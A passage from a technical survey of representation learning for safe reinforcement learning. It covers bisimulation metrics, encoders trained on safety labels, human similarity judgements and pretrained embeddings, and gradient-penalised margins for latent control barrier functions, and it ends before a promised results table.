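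To get usable encodings, Castro and colleagues take the distance between two states and subtract half of each state's distance from itself. The corrected distance between D and A is 0.225, but their risks differ by 0.45. The value bound therefore fails, and the error is dangerous because the distance understates the difference in risk. They give a similar example with rewards, in which two values differ by 1.8 but the corrected distance is only 1.29. In randomly generated environments, they found that the corrected distance was on average larger than the difference in value. That is enough for learning a game, but not for a safety guarantee, which has to cover every pair of states.

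Castro and colleagues added MICo to several existing agents and tested them on 60 Atari games, where it consistently improved overall scores. More recent work extends behavioural distances to other uses. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) uses the fixed-policy version to train the encoder of a model that predicts the future for planning. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) compares states from different environments. In principle, this could let designers compare a real situation with a simulated one in which accidents do no harm.

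### When the training signal leaves out the danger

An encoder trained only on reward can merge a safe state with a dangerous one. Suppose a delivery robot always rolls forward and gets a reward of 1 when it delivers its parcel two steps later. In one state, the corridor is empty. In another, a toddler stands at the top of the stairs, and the robot has a 30% chance of knocking the child down as it passes. The robot delivers the parcel on time in both cases, so the rewards are identical at every step and the fixed-policy distance is zero. An encoder that matches this distance perfectly gives both states the same encoding.

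If the designer uses the persistent catastrophe cost instead of the reward, the optimal plan moves 0.3 of the probability from safety to catastrophe, and the distance becomes 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) argues more generally that bisimulation encodings mainly capture the features on which the reward depends, so an incomplete reward can leave out features the agent needs.

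Subtracting a penalty from the reward doesn't fully solve this. An action with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 has a net reward of zero, the same as an action with neither. A designer can instead compare rewards and costs separately and add the two absolute differences. The same proof then shows that the distance limits the differences in both expected reward and expected cost.

Another approach drops the reward. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) trains an encoder to capture what the agent can control, now and later. This encoding might retain the toddler, since the robot can push the child. But the distance has no term for harm, so pushing a toddler and pushing an empty box could count equally.

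Even with the right costs, averaging over actions can hide danger. The two landings have drops on opposite sides. If a policy turns left or right with equal probability, and a turn towards the drop has a cost of 1, the average immediate cost is 0.5 on both landings. If nothing else differs, the fixed-policy distance between them is zero, although the turn that is safe on one landing is fatal on the other.

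Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar problem with rewards and revised the metric to compare state-action pairs. Under the revised metric, turning left on one landing is at distance 1 from turning left on the other. They also state a value bound for these pairs, the form a cautious agent needs to judge each action separately.

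Zhang and colleagues compute the distance between two states by averaging over independently drawn actions. The distance between the two landings is then 0.5, but so is the distance between either landing and itself. A cautious agent would therefore have to use the distances between state-action pairs directly.

### Collapse when catastrophes are rare

Fixed-policy distances shrink when the training signal rarely changes. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prove that the largest distance between any two states is at most the largest difference in average immediate reward divided by 1 − γ. If every recorded cost is zero, every distance is zero, and the encoder can meet its training target by giving all states the same encoding, a failure known as collapse.

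A good mentor makes collapse more likely. If the mentor never causes a catastrophe, the cost of following its policy is zero from every state, so the fixed-policy metric puts the top of the stairs at distance zero from the middle of an empty room. This is accurate while the mentor stays in control, but the agent needs to know whether an action that is safe in one state is also safe in the other, and rolling forward is safe only in the empty room. The original metric separates the two states because it compares every action, but it requires the costs of the fatal actions, for example from a simulator or accident records.

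If the data contain only a few catastrophes, most distances between states may be too small for a network to learn accurately. For environments without randomness, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong show that the average distance between visited states equals the average difference in their immediate rewards, divided by 1 − γ. Suppose a simulator restarts after each catastrophe, gives a reward of −1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, and records one catastrophe per 10,000 steps. With γ = 0.9, the average distance is about 0.002. These distances are correct, since most states are far from any catastrophe, but a network whose distances are off by 0.01 can't tell most of them apart.

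The opposite failure is explosion. If the learned model predicts next encodings that are farther apart than the current ones, the training targets grow, the encodings spread out to match them, and the cycle repeats. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prevent this by keeping the encodings and predictions inside a ball whose diameter equals the largest possible distance in the true metric. With persistent costs scaled by 0.1 and γ = 0.9, that diameter would be 1.

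Two additions to training help prevent the encodings from collapsing. The first gives the agent a bonus reward for reaching states that its model predicts badly, which creates differences in reward even where the task provides none. The second trains a network to infer the agent's action from the encodings before and after it, so the encoder has to retain information about whatever the agent's actions change.

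In one test, an agent had to balance a pole on a cart but earned reward only when the pole was within 1% of the usual range of angles. DBC did poorly, while soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm without a behavioural distance, solved the task. The repaired version of DBC did as well as SAC once its encodings were confined. When Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong added irrelevant random numbers to the observations, SAC failed too, but the confined version with bonus rewards still succeeded. In a second task, driving an underpowered car up a hill, every method without the bonus earned close to zero reward.

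The bonus is a poor fit for a cautious agent outside a simulator, because it rewards the agent for entering places it can't predict. It also becomes part of the reward in the metric, so two states can be far apart only because the agent's model is worse in one of them. Predicting the action has neither drawback, since it works on whatever data the agent already has. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong themselves warn that an encoder that discards information that seems irrelevant could lead to unsafe decisions in new situations.

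In the February 2026 preprint *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, Liang, Liu and colleagues replace the observed rewards in the metric with random samples from a network's reward predictions. Each prediction is a bell curve with a minimum spread, so two samples almost never match exactly. They prove that the expected largest distance stays above zero even in regions without reward.

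But the separation in that proof comes from the predictor's noise. If two states have the same predicted reward with a standard deviation of 0.1, their samples differ by 0.11 on average, whether one state is dangerous or both are safe. The noise keeps the encoder from collapsing but provides no information about risk. The method's prediction target could be more useful for safety. The network learns to predict the total discounted reward over several steps, so if a designer used costs instead, its predictions could start to differ several steps before a catastrophe.

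Liang and colleagues report success rates of 87.9% and 98.4% on two difficult simulated robot-arm tasks, well above the other methods they tested, with three training runs per task. They also use the metric to reward exploration. In one maze, their agent visited 87% of the area in 100,000 steps, compared with 71% for the best alternative. They didn't train an encoder for the mazes, so this result supports the exploration bonus but not the learned encoding.

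### How well the learned distances work

The main experiments on these encoders use task rewards, such as points for running or reaching a target, and don't count accidents. They show how well an encoder can learn a behavioural distance and whether that distance helps an agent learn. The case for using catastrophe costs in place of task rewards rests on the mathematics.

Zhang and colleagues tested their revised metric on nine simulated control tasks in which the agent sees only images. They started from DrQ-v2, an algorithm without a behavioural distance, and added either MICo or SimSR. SimSR is a related method that avoids positive distances between a state and itself. They then replaced the original metric in each with their revised one. The table shows the average of their published scores after a million steps, out of a maximum of 1,000.

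| Method | Average score | Tasks on which it beat DrQ-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | 401 | – |
| MICo | 298 | 2 of 9 |
| SimSR | 311 | 2 of 9 |
| MICo, revised metric | 527 | 8 of 9 |
| SimSR, revised metric | 513 | 9 of 9 |
| TACO | 560 | 9 of 9 |

The original metrics made the agent worse on most tasks, and the revised ones made it better. On one reaching task, the revision raised MICo's score from 307 to 963. But each average for MICo and SimSR comes from only three training runs, and Zhang and colleagues copied the scores for DrQ-v2 and TACO from another paper. TACO, which doesn't use a behavioural distance, has the highest average. It trains its encoder to relate the current state and a sequence of actions to the states that follow.

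Luo and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, covering 34 tasks and 370 combinations of task and noise. They tested five methods based on behavioural distances, including DBC, MICo and SimSR, and two without them, SAC and DeepMDP. DeepMDP trains an encoder to predict rewards and its own next encoding. SimSR did best when observations were lists of measurements, and RAP, which also uses behavioural distances, did best on images. DBC consistently did worst, while SAC and DeepMDP were strong on both kinds of task.

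Most of SimSR's advantage came from other parts of the method. It learns to predict its next encoding, as DeepMDP does, and it also rescales every encoding to the same length. When Luo and colleagues added a similar rescaling step to DeepMDP, its score on a difficult finger-turning task rose from 168 to 926, slightly above SimSR's 917 with the same step. DBC scored below 100 on that task with or without rescaling.

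To measure the encodings directly, Luo and colleagues defined a denoising factor. They take the average distance between the encodings of random pairs of observations, subtract the average for pairs that differ only in noise, and divide the result by the sum of the two averages. If random pairs are 1.0 apart and noise pairs 0.25 apart, the factor is 0.75/1.25, or 0.6. For a perfect encoder, noise pairs are 0 apart and the factor is 1.

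They then trained separate encoders on the behavioural distance alone. These removed some noise, but less than encoders trained only to predict their next encoding. Adding a behavioural distance to that prediction task generally brought no further improvement. The behavioural distance therefore contributed little in these tests, even though it is the part of the method with a value bound.

Grey video backgrounds, a common test for these methods, were also easier than earlier papers had suggested, and barely harder than plain backgrounds. Random pixel noise was the hardest background. On tasks where the input was a list of measurements, all methods did much worse when Luo and colleagues mixed strong noise into the useful coordinates through random weighted sums. Every method also struggled when agents trained with one still picture in the background and then faced a different one.

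The denoising factor can also miss the errors that matter most for safety. Suppose 1% of the states an agent visits are dangerous, and an encoder merges them with safe ones. Only about 2% of random pairs contain one dangerous and one safe state, so this error barely changes the average distance, and the encoder can still score close to 1.

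## Learning encodings from safety labels, human comparisons and pretraining

Behavioural distances added little to simpler training tasks in the comparison by Luo and colleagues, but researchers have also trained encoders on the images themselves, records of safety violations, people's judgements of similarity, and large collections of general text and pictures. The choice of source matters because training penalises an encoder for losing some differences between states and lets it discard the rest.

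### Rebuilding the image

An autoencoder consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that list. Training reduces the reconstruction error, usually the sum of squared pixel differences between the original and rebuilt images. It requires no labels or examples of failures, so the data is easy to collect.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) also adds random noise to the list before decoding, and penalises the encoder for passing on more information than necessary. Because the decoder has to reconstruct the image despite the noise, lists that are close together have to produce images that look alike.

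An encoder trained to reconstruct images can discard a small hazard because the hazard contributes little to the squared error. Suppose a greyscale image has 84 by 84 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and a toddler at the far end of a corridor fills nine of them, each 0.5 darker than the floor. Omitting the toddler adds 9 × 0.25, or 2.25, to the squared error, while ignoring a change of 0.05 in the brightness of the whole image adds 7,056 × 0.0025, or about 17.6. A network that can encode only one of the two therefore has a lower error if it encodes the brightness change.

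In *Model-Free Episodic Control*, Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016) compared a VAE with an untrained encoding. Their agent keeps a table for each action, listing encoded states and the highest total reward that followed the action in each. In a new state, the agent averages the rewards stored for the nearest states in each table and picks the action with the highest average. One version encoded each image as 64 randomly weighted sums of its pixels, the random projection described earlier. The other used 64 numbers from a VAE trained on a million frames from an agent that acted at random.

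On five Atari games, the VAE and random projection did about equally well, except in *Frostbite*, where the VAE did noticeably worse. Blundell and colleagues suggest that the VAE had very poor training data there because an agent acting at random doesn't get far in that game. The Atari games were also an easy test of distance because they have no randomness after the start, so the agent often returned to exactly the same state, about 10% of the time in *Frostbite* and 60% in *Q\*bert*. In Labyrinth, a set of 3D environments with random starting positions, exact matches occurred less than 0.1% of the time, and the VAE beat random projection.

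Neither result is about safety, and this kind of memory would be a bad basis for it because the table keeps only the highest reward. An action that succeeded once and then failed nine times still looks good. But the *Frostbite* problem also applies to an encoder trained on recordings of careful drivers, because they rarely approach the top of a staircase.

A later method, Neural Episodic Control (2017), keeps the memory but trains the image encoder with the rest of the agent, as *Random Projection in Neural Episodic Control* (2019) explains. Errors in predicted reward therefore affect the encoding too.

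### Adding violations to the prediction task

Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022) introduce Safe SLAC in *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*. The method compresses a sequence of 64-by-64 colour images into an encoding of 232 numbers, from which a model predicts the next image, the reward and whether a safety violation occurs. The loss used to train the encoding adds up the three prediction errors and a fourth term, which keeps the encoding inferred from each new image close to the one the model predicted. Safe SLAC extends SLAC, which has no loss term for violations.

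The new term is small compared with the image error. With the noise variance of 0.4 that Hogewind and colleagues use, and brightness between 0 and 1, an error of 0.05 in every value of the image adds about 38 to the loss. Giving a probability of only 1% to a violation that then happens adds 4.6. The image can still dominate what the encoder keeps, but the new term now penalizes dropping a small hazard.

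Hogewind and colleagues tested Safe SLAC on six tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulations in which a robot has to reach a goal, or push a box to it, while avoiding hazards. It kept its violations within the limit on nearly all six. With one robot it slightly exceeded the limit until they tripled the speed at which the penalty for violations adapts, which reduced its reward somewhat. In the box-pushing task it stayed safe but barely improved, probably because the box blocks the camera. LAMBDA, a more complicated method that also learns from images, needed less experience on one of the harder tasks, but Safe SLAC eventually overtook it there. They didn't test a version without the violation term, so it's unclear how much of the result is due to the encoding.

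*State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning with Pixel Observations* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trains its encoder on a similar mixture and then fits a "barrier-like" function to the encodings. The function should be positive for safe states and negative for unsafe ones, and its value may fall only gradually from step to step. If the constant that controls this is 0.5, an agent in a state valued at 0.3 must choose an action whose expected next state has a value above 0.2. Zhan and colleagues report significantly fewer violations during training than with existing methods. They offer no formal guarantee, because the camera doesn't show the whole state.

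### Learning from safety labels

A safety label is usually 1 for a step that breaks a safety rule and 0 for any other step. Almost all steps are labeled 0, so the raw labels are nearly useless for training until they are spread back over the steps that led to the violation.

Cen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Feasibility Consistent Representation Learning for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a feasibility score, which despite its name is higher for more dangerous states. It is the expected value of the largest discounted cost still to come:

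F(s, a) = expected value of [ max over t of γ^t × c_t ],

where c_t is the cost t steps ahead. With γ = 0.9, a state that is certain to lead to a violation in exactly three steps scores 0.729, and the violation itself scores 1. As γ approaches 1, the score approaches the probability of at least one violation under the current policy. If every violation is a catastrophe, that is the long-run risk.

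The encoder learns to predict both the next encoding, from the current encoding and the action, and the score. The target for the score is the larger of the current cost and γ times the predicted score one step later. The score depends on the action, but the network predicts it from the state alone, so it predicts a distribution over ranges of scores instead of one number.

Cen and colleagues prove that along any recorded path, the score changes no more from step to step, on average, than the usual sum of discounted costs. Part of this advantage comes from the difference in scale. Suppose a robot enters a hazard at step 3, stays in it through step 7 and is safe at step 8, where the path ends. The score changes by an average of 0.16 per step and the sum by 0.65. But the sum peaks at about 4.1 and the score at 1, and dividing the sum by its peak also reduces its average change to 0.16. The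 proof also concerns change over time rather than with distance in an encoding. Their plots are better evidence. Over one region of a simulated task, with both quantities rescaled, the estimated score was much less noisy than the estimated sum and matched the unsafe areas better.

They tested the method on nine simulated robot tasks, six with lists of measurements and three with images. The underlying algorithms keep adjusting a penalty until the cost meets a set limit, so a better encoding shows up mainly as more reward at the same cost. For two of the harder tasks, with a limit of 10, they also removed parts of the method:

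| Version | PointGoal2: reward | PointGoal2: cost | PointButton1: reward | PointButton1: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 12.7 | 10.0 | 10.7 | 9.8 |
| Without predicting the next encoding | 10.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 | 9.6 |
| Without predicting the score | 7.1 | 9.8 | 9.0 | 10.2 |
| Encoding alone, without raw features | 5.9 | 9.7 | 7.3 | 9.6 |

Predicting the score clearly helped. But the full method gives the agent its raw features as well as the encoding, and the agent did worst when it had only the encoding. Cen and colleagues suggest that the encoding loses information about the reward, such as the distance to the goal. That loss would be acceptable if the encoding were used only to measure danger.

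On the image tasks, they compared the method with two encoders that learn without cost labels. The agent using CURL, which learns to match altered copies of the same image, hardly moved towards its goal on one task. The agent using SPR, which learns from successive frames, exceeded the cost limit on two tasks. In a separate test on two tasks that use lists of measurements as input, the feasibility score's advantage was largest under strict limits and almost disappeared when the limit was above 30.

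### Counting the steps to a violation

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* keeps more detail in the label. After each episode, a program labels every state with the number of steps that passed before a violation, or with the longest horizon the method considers if there was no violation. A network learns to predict the probability of each label by minimizing the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual label. If half of the visits to a state led to a violation after three steps and the rest led to none, the network should learn to give a probability of 0.5 to "three" and 0.5 to the longest horizon. The agent receives these probabilities as extra state coordinates.

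The paper adds these coordinates to four existing algorithms for learning under a safety limit. In one task, a simulated hand has to turn a pen without dropping it:

| Algorithm | Drops in training, without → with | Final return, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6,667 → 4,797 | 4,154 → 7,176 |
| TRPO-PID | 6,629 → 5,311 | 4,809 → 5,963 |
| SauteRL | 9,100 → 6,316 | 3,831 → 4,094 |
| CRPO | 5,752 → 4,626 | 7,893 → 8,800 |

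The number of drops fell by 20–31%, and the agents also handled the pen better. In a driving simulator, CPO's success rate rose from 9% to 47%, while its total cost fell from 2,715 to 1,997. In two navigation tasks, the gains were mostly in reward. In one, CPO's return rose from 6.25 to 11.63, while its cost per 100 steps fell only from 1.61 to 1.49.

In the same navigation task, danger was harder to learn from images than from laser ranges. With colour images, CPO's return was 2.54 and its cost was 2.0 per 100 steps. Adding the extra coordinates raised the return to 8.13 and lowered the cost to 1.7, but the agent still did worse than with a laser.

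The detail in the distribution seems to matter. CPO did not improve when the researchers replaced the distribution with a single number, the expected chance of a violation under the current policy, because CPO already estimates something similar. Using data from many earlier policies also worked better than using data from only the latest one.

The label has two weaknesses as a measure of risk. First, as the paper acknowledges, it counts the steps to a violation without considering whether the agent can still avoid it. A robot at the start of a long one-way track towards a cliff can no longer avoid falling, but its state looks safe because the violation is many steps away. Second, like fixed-policy distances, the label makes a hazard look safe if earlier versions of the agent always avoided it.

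An agent could measure distance directly between two of these lists of probabilities. States would then be close if violations tended to follow them after similar delays. The encoding from Cen and colleagues doesn't guarantee this, because neither of its training tasks constrains the distance between a dangerous state and a safe one. The tasks only require that a second network can compute the score from the encoding, and that network may be very steep. If its smoothness constant is 100, two encodings that are 0.005 apart can have scores that differ by 0.5. An agent with a threshold ε of 0.1 would treat them as the same state.

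### Pulling safe and unsafe states apart

Contrastive learning trains an encoder on pairs, so that the loss itself contains the distance. Doan, Le and Ta (2025), in *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning*, label a state unsafe if it is itself a violation or if some action there can lead straight into one. The loss for a pair is then

- the squared distance between the encodings, if the labels match;
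- 10 minus the squared distance, or zero if that is negative, if the labels differ.

If training drove this loss to zero, all the safe states would sit at one point and all the unsafe states at another, at least √10 (about 3.2) away. The encoder must also support image reconstruction, which works against such a complete collapse.

While exploring, the agent stores up to 100 encodings of unsafe states it has visited. At each step, it compares its current encoding with ten of these, chosen at random. If the average distance is below 2.5, it flags the current state as unsafe. It then usually replaces the proposed action if a separate safety critic rates that action below average.

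Doan and colleagues tested the new agent in three small simulated mazes, where stepping into lava ends the attempt and the only reward is at the exit. They compared it with a standard agent (DQN), two versions of DQN with encodings from autoencoders, and an agent that applied the safety critic in every state. That last agent had the fewest violations but never reached the exit, because it kept rejecting harmless actions and stayed near the start. The new agent earned the highest returns in two of the three mazes. It had more violations than the over-cautious agent but far fewer than the agents with no safety check. Each result comes from only three training runs, and returns varied a lot in the two harder mazes.

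The encoder was trained only on the easiest maze, but it also separated safe from unsafe states in the other two. This is encouraging, although the mazes look very similar.

The rule for flagging states averages distances, so it could miss a close match. If five of the ten stored encodings are 0.5 away and five are 6 away, the average is 3.25, and the agent treats the state as safe. Using the smallest distance would catch this case. More seriously, the rule also counts a state unlike anything in memory as safe, as do other methods that check only for similarity to known dangers.

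The labels also put all dangers in one group, so training would move the encodings of the two landings closer together, even though their drops are on opposite sides. In the mazes, the separate check on actions can deal with this.

### The price of a label

All these methods need violations to learn from. Before the first violation, every feasibility target is zero, every steps-to-violation label is the full horizon, and the memory of unsafe encodings is empty. Even the best agent in the pen task dropped the pen more than 4,600 times during training. Those failures are harmless in a simulator, but letting a delivery robot fall down stairs that often during training would be unacceptable.

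Besides simulators and accident records, designers can use a harmless event that stands in for an accident. For example, they could paint a line half a metre before the top step and count each crossing as a violation. The encoder would then learn about the line, which helps to the extent that crossing it predicts a fall.

### Asking people which behaviours are alike

People can recognise many dangers without having seen the accident. They are also better at comparing things than at putting numbers on them. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, use this to train an encoder for robot movements. A person watches three movements and picks the two that are most alike. If these are P and Q and the odd one out is N, the loss is

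max(0, d(P, Q) − d(P, N) + α) + max(0, d(P, Q) − d(Q, N) + α),

where d is the squared distance between two encodings and α is a margin. For instance, if α = 1, d(P, Q) = 1, d(P, N) = 1.5 and d(Q, N) = 4, the first term is 0.5 and the second is zero. Training would then pull P and Q together or push N away from P, until N is far enough from both. This is called a triplet loss.

They first tested the idea with simulated people. A program answered the questions using four known features of a robot arm's movement, including the height of its hand above the table and its distance from a laptop. The encoder reduced 2,037 raw numbers per movement to six. They then used linear regression to predict the four features from the six numbers. They also tested how well the encoding helped a network learn which of two movements a simulated person would prefer.

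With 1,000 answers, the encoder beat all the alternatives on both tests, including a VAE, an untrained random network and encoders trained on preferences. With only 100, its predictions of preferences for the arm were no better than random. Starting from a VAE improved results in a simple grid world but worsened them for the arm, where the VAE alone did badly. The untrained network often beat the encoders trained on preferences. Bobu and colleagues think this is because those encoders picked up accidental patterns in their training data.

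Then they recruited ten people, aged 20 to 28 and mostly with a technical background, who each answered 100 comparisons. This version had only two features, the distances to the table and the laptop. The encoding trained on everyone's answers was about twice as good as a random network at predicting these features. An encoding trained without a person's answers also helped predict that person's preferences, so one group's answers may be useful for others. The gains in predicting preferences were much smaller than in simulation.

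This result warrants caution. The researchers had told the participants which two features mattered, and acknowledge that this almost "engineered" the answers. Some participants judged the same movements differently from different camera angles. Others struggled when movements differed in both features, because they had to decide which difference mattered more.

Bobu and colleagues asked people about similarity in general. A designer could instead ask which two movements are most alike in how dangerous they are, without having to crash a robot. But people can judge only what they can see. If a floor is wet and the animation doesn't show it, a safe movement and a dangerous one look the same and end up close together in the encoding.

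Comparisons also show the order of the risks but not their sizes. Three movements with risks of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 would get the same answer as three with risks of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.90, and the loss requires the same margin in both cases. The encoding may therefore place a movement with a risk of 0.90 no farther away than one with a risk of 0.04. This makes L large, and the designer can't tell from the answers how large.

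### Encoders trained on general data

Pretraining means training an encoder on a large general dataset before using it for a particular task. A robot might use an encoder trained on photographs and captions. An agent whose state is a document, such as a program that reads maintenance logs and decides whether to restart a pump, might use a text embedding. The designer needs little or no new data but cannot choose which differences between inputs the encoder learned to keep.

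Text is a hard case because one word can reverse the danger. "The valve is closed" and "the valve is not closed" share almost all their words, as do log entries permitting and forbidding a restart.

Programs usually compare text embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports from earlier research that sentence pairs such as "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" have a high cosine similarity. This might be harmless if paraphrases scored higher. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) checks this with a headline about polar bears and obesity, a close paraphrase of it, and its negation. The paraphrase should be much closer to the original than the negation is, but with most of the general-purpose embeddings tested, it is not.

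*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) found something similar with GTE-large-en-v1.5, a widely available model. Among the sentences compared, a reference answer and its exact opposite were the second most similar pair.

These are individual examples, so they show that the error happens but not how common it is. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) more systematically compares how far embeddings move when a sentence is negated with how far they move under "fuzzing", a different kind of change to the text. Some models' embeddings did not separate sentences with the same meaning from sentences with different meanings, but others did. Some were also highly sensitive to word position. Anyone using a text embedding for safety should therefore test that particular model.

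*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examines a model that encodes images and text in the same space. Adding "not" to a concept moved its embedding by 31% of the embedding's length. If both embeddings have the same length, their cosine similarity is still about 0.95. Different concepts moved in a similar direction, and this direction alone ranked images correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the encoder does retain information about negation, but cosine similarity, the standard score, makes poor use of it. A designer could stretch that direction, as with the distance to the top step among hundreds of irrelevant coordinates, but a ranking that is wrong about 30% of the time is a weak basis for a safety decision.

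*Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) tests 24 common models on physical measurements and finds that their similarity scores depend much more on wording than on quantity. A log that mixes units could therefore produce both kinds of error. "9 bar" is worded like "90 bar", which is ten times the pressure, and unlike "900 kPa", which is the same pressure. Recalibrating the scores did not help much in the paper's tests. A simpler solution is to extract the readings from the text and give them to the agent as numbers in fixed units.

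For negation, *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* proposes further training on triples of sentences written by a large language model. This resembles the training in SIRL, except that a language model replaces the human participants. The method is easy to apply and needs no accident data, but it will probably fix only the kinds of reversal that the triples cover. Training on "not" may do little for "before" and "after", or for "open" and "shut".

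Image encoders probably have a similar blind spot. Training on captions favours the details people mention, and few people who photograph a bus shelter mention that its glass is clean.

### Cost, failures and typical errors

| Training signal | Data | Needs failures? | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | A million unlabelled frames for Blundell and colleagues | No | Wrongly near if the hazard is small in the image; wrongly far if the background changes |
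| Safety labels | 2 million simulated steps with costs for Cen and colleagues | Yes | Wrongly near for dangers that have not yet caused a violation |
| Human comparisons | 1,000 answers from ten people for Bobu and colleagues | No | Wrongly near if people can't see the hazard |
| Pretraining | Little or no new data | No | Wrongly near if one word or digit reverses the danger; wrongly far if only the wording differs |

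None of these studies compares all four signals on the same task, so the table doesn't show which is best. Human comparisons look like a good choice for a designer who must avoid accidents, but they have the least evidence about danger, while safety labels have the most, nearly all of it from simulators.

The signals can be combined. Bobu and colleagues suggest that training without labels could remove much of the irrelevant detail, and that human comparisons could then refine the result. When they tried this starting from a VAE, it helped in one environment and hurt in the other. Later training can't recover information about the hazard if the first encoder has discarded it.

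Combining signals also helps only if they miss different things. Clean glass is a problem for three of the four signals, because it barely changes the image, people watching a video may not notice it, and captions rarely mention it. A crash label would at least penalise an encoder for ignoring any faint reflections that the camera recorded.

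## Making risk estimates smooth, and what wrong smoothness assumptions cost

Even if an encoding keeps the information about every hazard, a second function turns it into a risk estimate, and that estimate can change too sharply to give any warning. Designers can smooth the estimate without changing the encoding by penalising steepness during training or by using labels that begin before the failure. They can also assume a smoothness constant and use it to decide what is safe to try. In each case, they need some idea of how steeply the true risk changes.

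### Why a classifier gives no warning

The usual training data are images that a person has labeled as safe or failed. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) points out that this labeling is far easier than scoring how close each image is to failure. A network learns a margin function from these labels, which should be positive for safe states and negative for failed ones. In the baseline version, safe states should score at least 0.75 and failed ones at most −0.75.

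Such labels contain no information about distance. A robot one centimetre from the top step and a robot two metres away are both labelled "safe", so training pushes both scores above 0.75. Just past the edge, the score should be below −0.75. If two states on either side of the edge are 0.01 apart in the encoding, the score has to change by at least 1.5 over that distance, so its smoothness constant is at least 150.

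An agent also has to look ahead, because a robot can be on the landing and already moving too fast to stop. Let ℓ(s) be the margin of state s. The safety value V is the lowest margin the agent will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(next state) }.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) explains that if V is negative, the agent will fail whatever it does. The paper still describes the margin as a learned classifier.

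Suppose one robot can stop 1.5 m before the edge of the stairs and another only 1 cm before it. If the margin is the distance to the edge in metres, their safety values are 1.5 and 0.01. If the margin is a classifier that outputs 1 before the edge and −1 beyond it, both values are 1, and a robot's value drops only when it is too late to brake.

This matters when a filter has to correct a robot's ordinary policy. A switching filter leaves the policy alone until the value of its proposed action falls below a threshold ε, then hands control to a separate safety policy. Nakamura and colleagues wanted a gentler filter, known as a control barrier function, which picks the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

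Q(s, a) − ε ≥ α × (V(s) − ε).

Here Q is a safety critic that estimates the safety value after action a, and α is a number below 1. With V = 0.45, ε = 0.05 and α = 0.85, the action must keep the value at or above 0.39. The value may fall only gradually, as in the method of Zhan and colleagues. This limit works only if slightly safer actions get slightly higher values. If a classifier is used as the margin, nearly all actions look equally safe until the last moment.

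### How the margin limits the value

Nakamura and colleagues prove a link between the steepness of the margin and that of the value. They use a discounted version of the safety value:

V(s) = (1 − γ) × ℓ(s) + γ × min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(next state) }.

Let L_ℓ and L_V be the smoothness constants of the margin and the value. Let L_f be the largest factor by which one step can increase the distance between two states when the agent takes the same action in both. If γL_f is below 1, then

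L_V ≤ L_ℓ × max{ 1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f) }.

The proof compares two states at distance d. If the present margin determines the minimum, the values differ by at most L_ℓ × d. If the future determines it, they differ by at most ((1 − γ)L_ℓ + γL_fL_V) × d. L_V is the smallest constant that works for every pair, so it can't exceed the larger of L_ℓ and (1 − γ)L_ℓ + γL_fL_V, and solving for L_V gives the theorem.

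The condition is strict. Nakamura and colleagues train with γ = 0.995, so L_f must be below about 1.005. At 1.004, the value can be 4.9 times as steep as the margin, and at 1.01 the theorem gives no limit. Even the simple car in their simulation fails the condition if we measure straight-line distance over position and heading. The car moves 0.1 units per step, so two cars with slightly different headings drift apart, which makes L_f about 1.05.

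The paper acknowledges that the assumptions may not hold in a learned encoding, and that the limit may be weak when a robot makes contact with objects. The theorem also gives only an upper limit. It shows that a smooth margin can keep the value smooth, but not that a steep margin always makes the value steep. The evidence that a steep margin can make the value steep comes from examples such as the two braking robots.

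### Penalising steepness between safe and failed states

LatentCBF, the method Nakamura and colleagues propose, smooths the margin with a gradient penalty. They borrowed it from a technique for training image generators. During training, the program repeatedly:

1. draws one safe and one failed state and encodes both;
2. picks a random point on the straight line between the two encodings;
3. measures the gradient there, which is how fast the margin changes per unit of distance in its steepest direction;
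4. penalises the squared difference between the gradient's length and a small target, 0.1 in the simulation.

Two other terms keep the margin useful. One raises the average score of safe states and lowers that of failed states, and the other penalises scores with the wrong sign. The method needs only "safe" and "failed" labels, and training the margin does not change the encoding.

If the slope is limited to 0.1, the margin can fall by at most 1 between a safe state and a failed state 10 units apart, and by at most 0.1 if they are one unit apart. The score therefore reflects distance in the encoding, which helps only if states closer to failure in the encoding are also more dangerous.

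### Results with a car and a bag of sweets

In the simulation, a car had to steer past two round obstacles using images and its heading. Over 100 runs without a filter, the largest one-step change in the margin averaged 1.2 for the ordinary classifier and 0.17 with the gradient penalty. Some of this reduction may be a change of scale, since a stronger penalty also tends to shrink the scores.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the mix of errors did. The margin marked fewer safe states as failed, down from 2.5% to 0.6% of all states. But it also marked more failed states as safe, which is the worse error for a cautious agent. These errors rose from 0.63% to 1.0% of all states, or from about 5% to 7% of the failed states.

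The next table shows how much each filter changed the car's turn rate when it intervened, and how many runs ended without a collision. The turn rate can range from −2 to 2. Without a filter, 41% of runs were safe.

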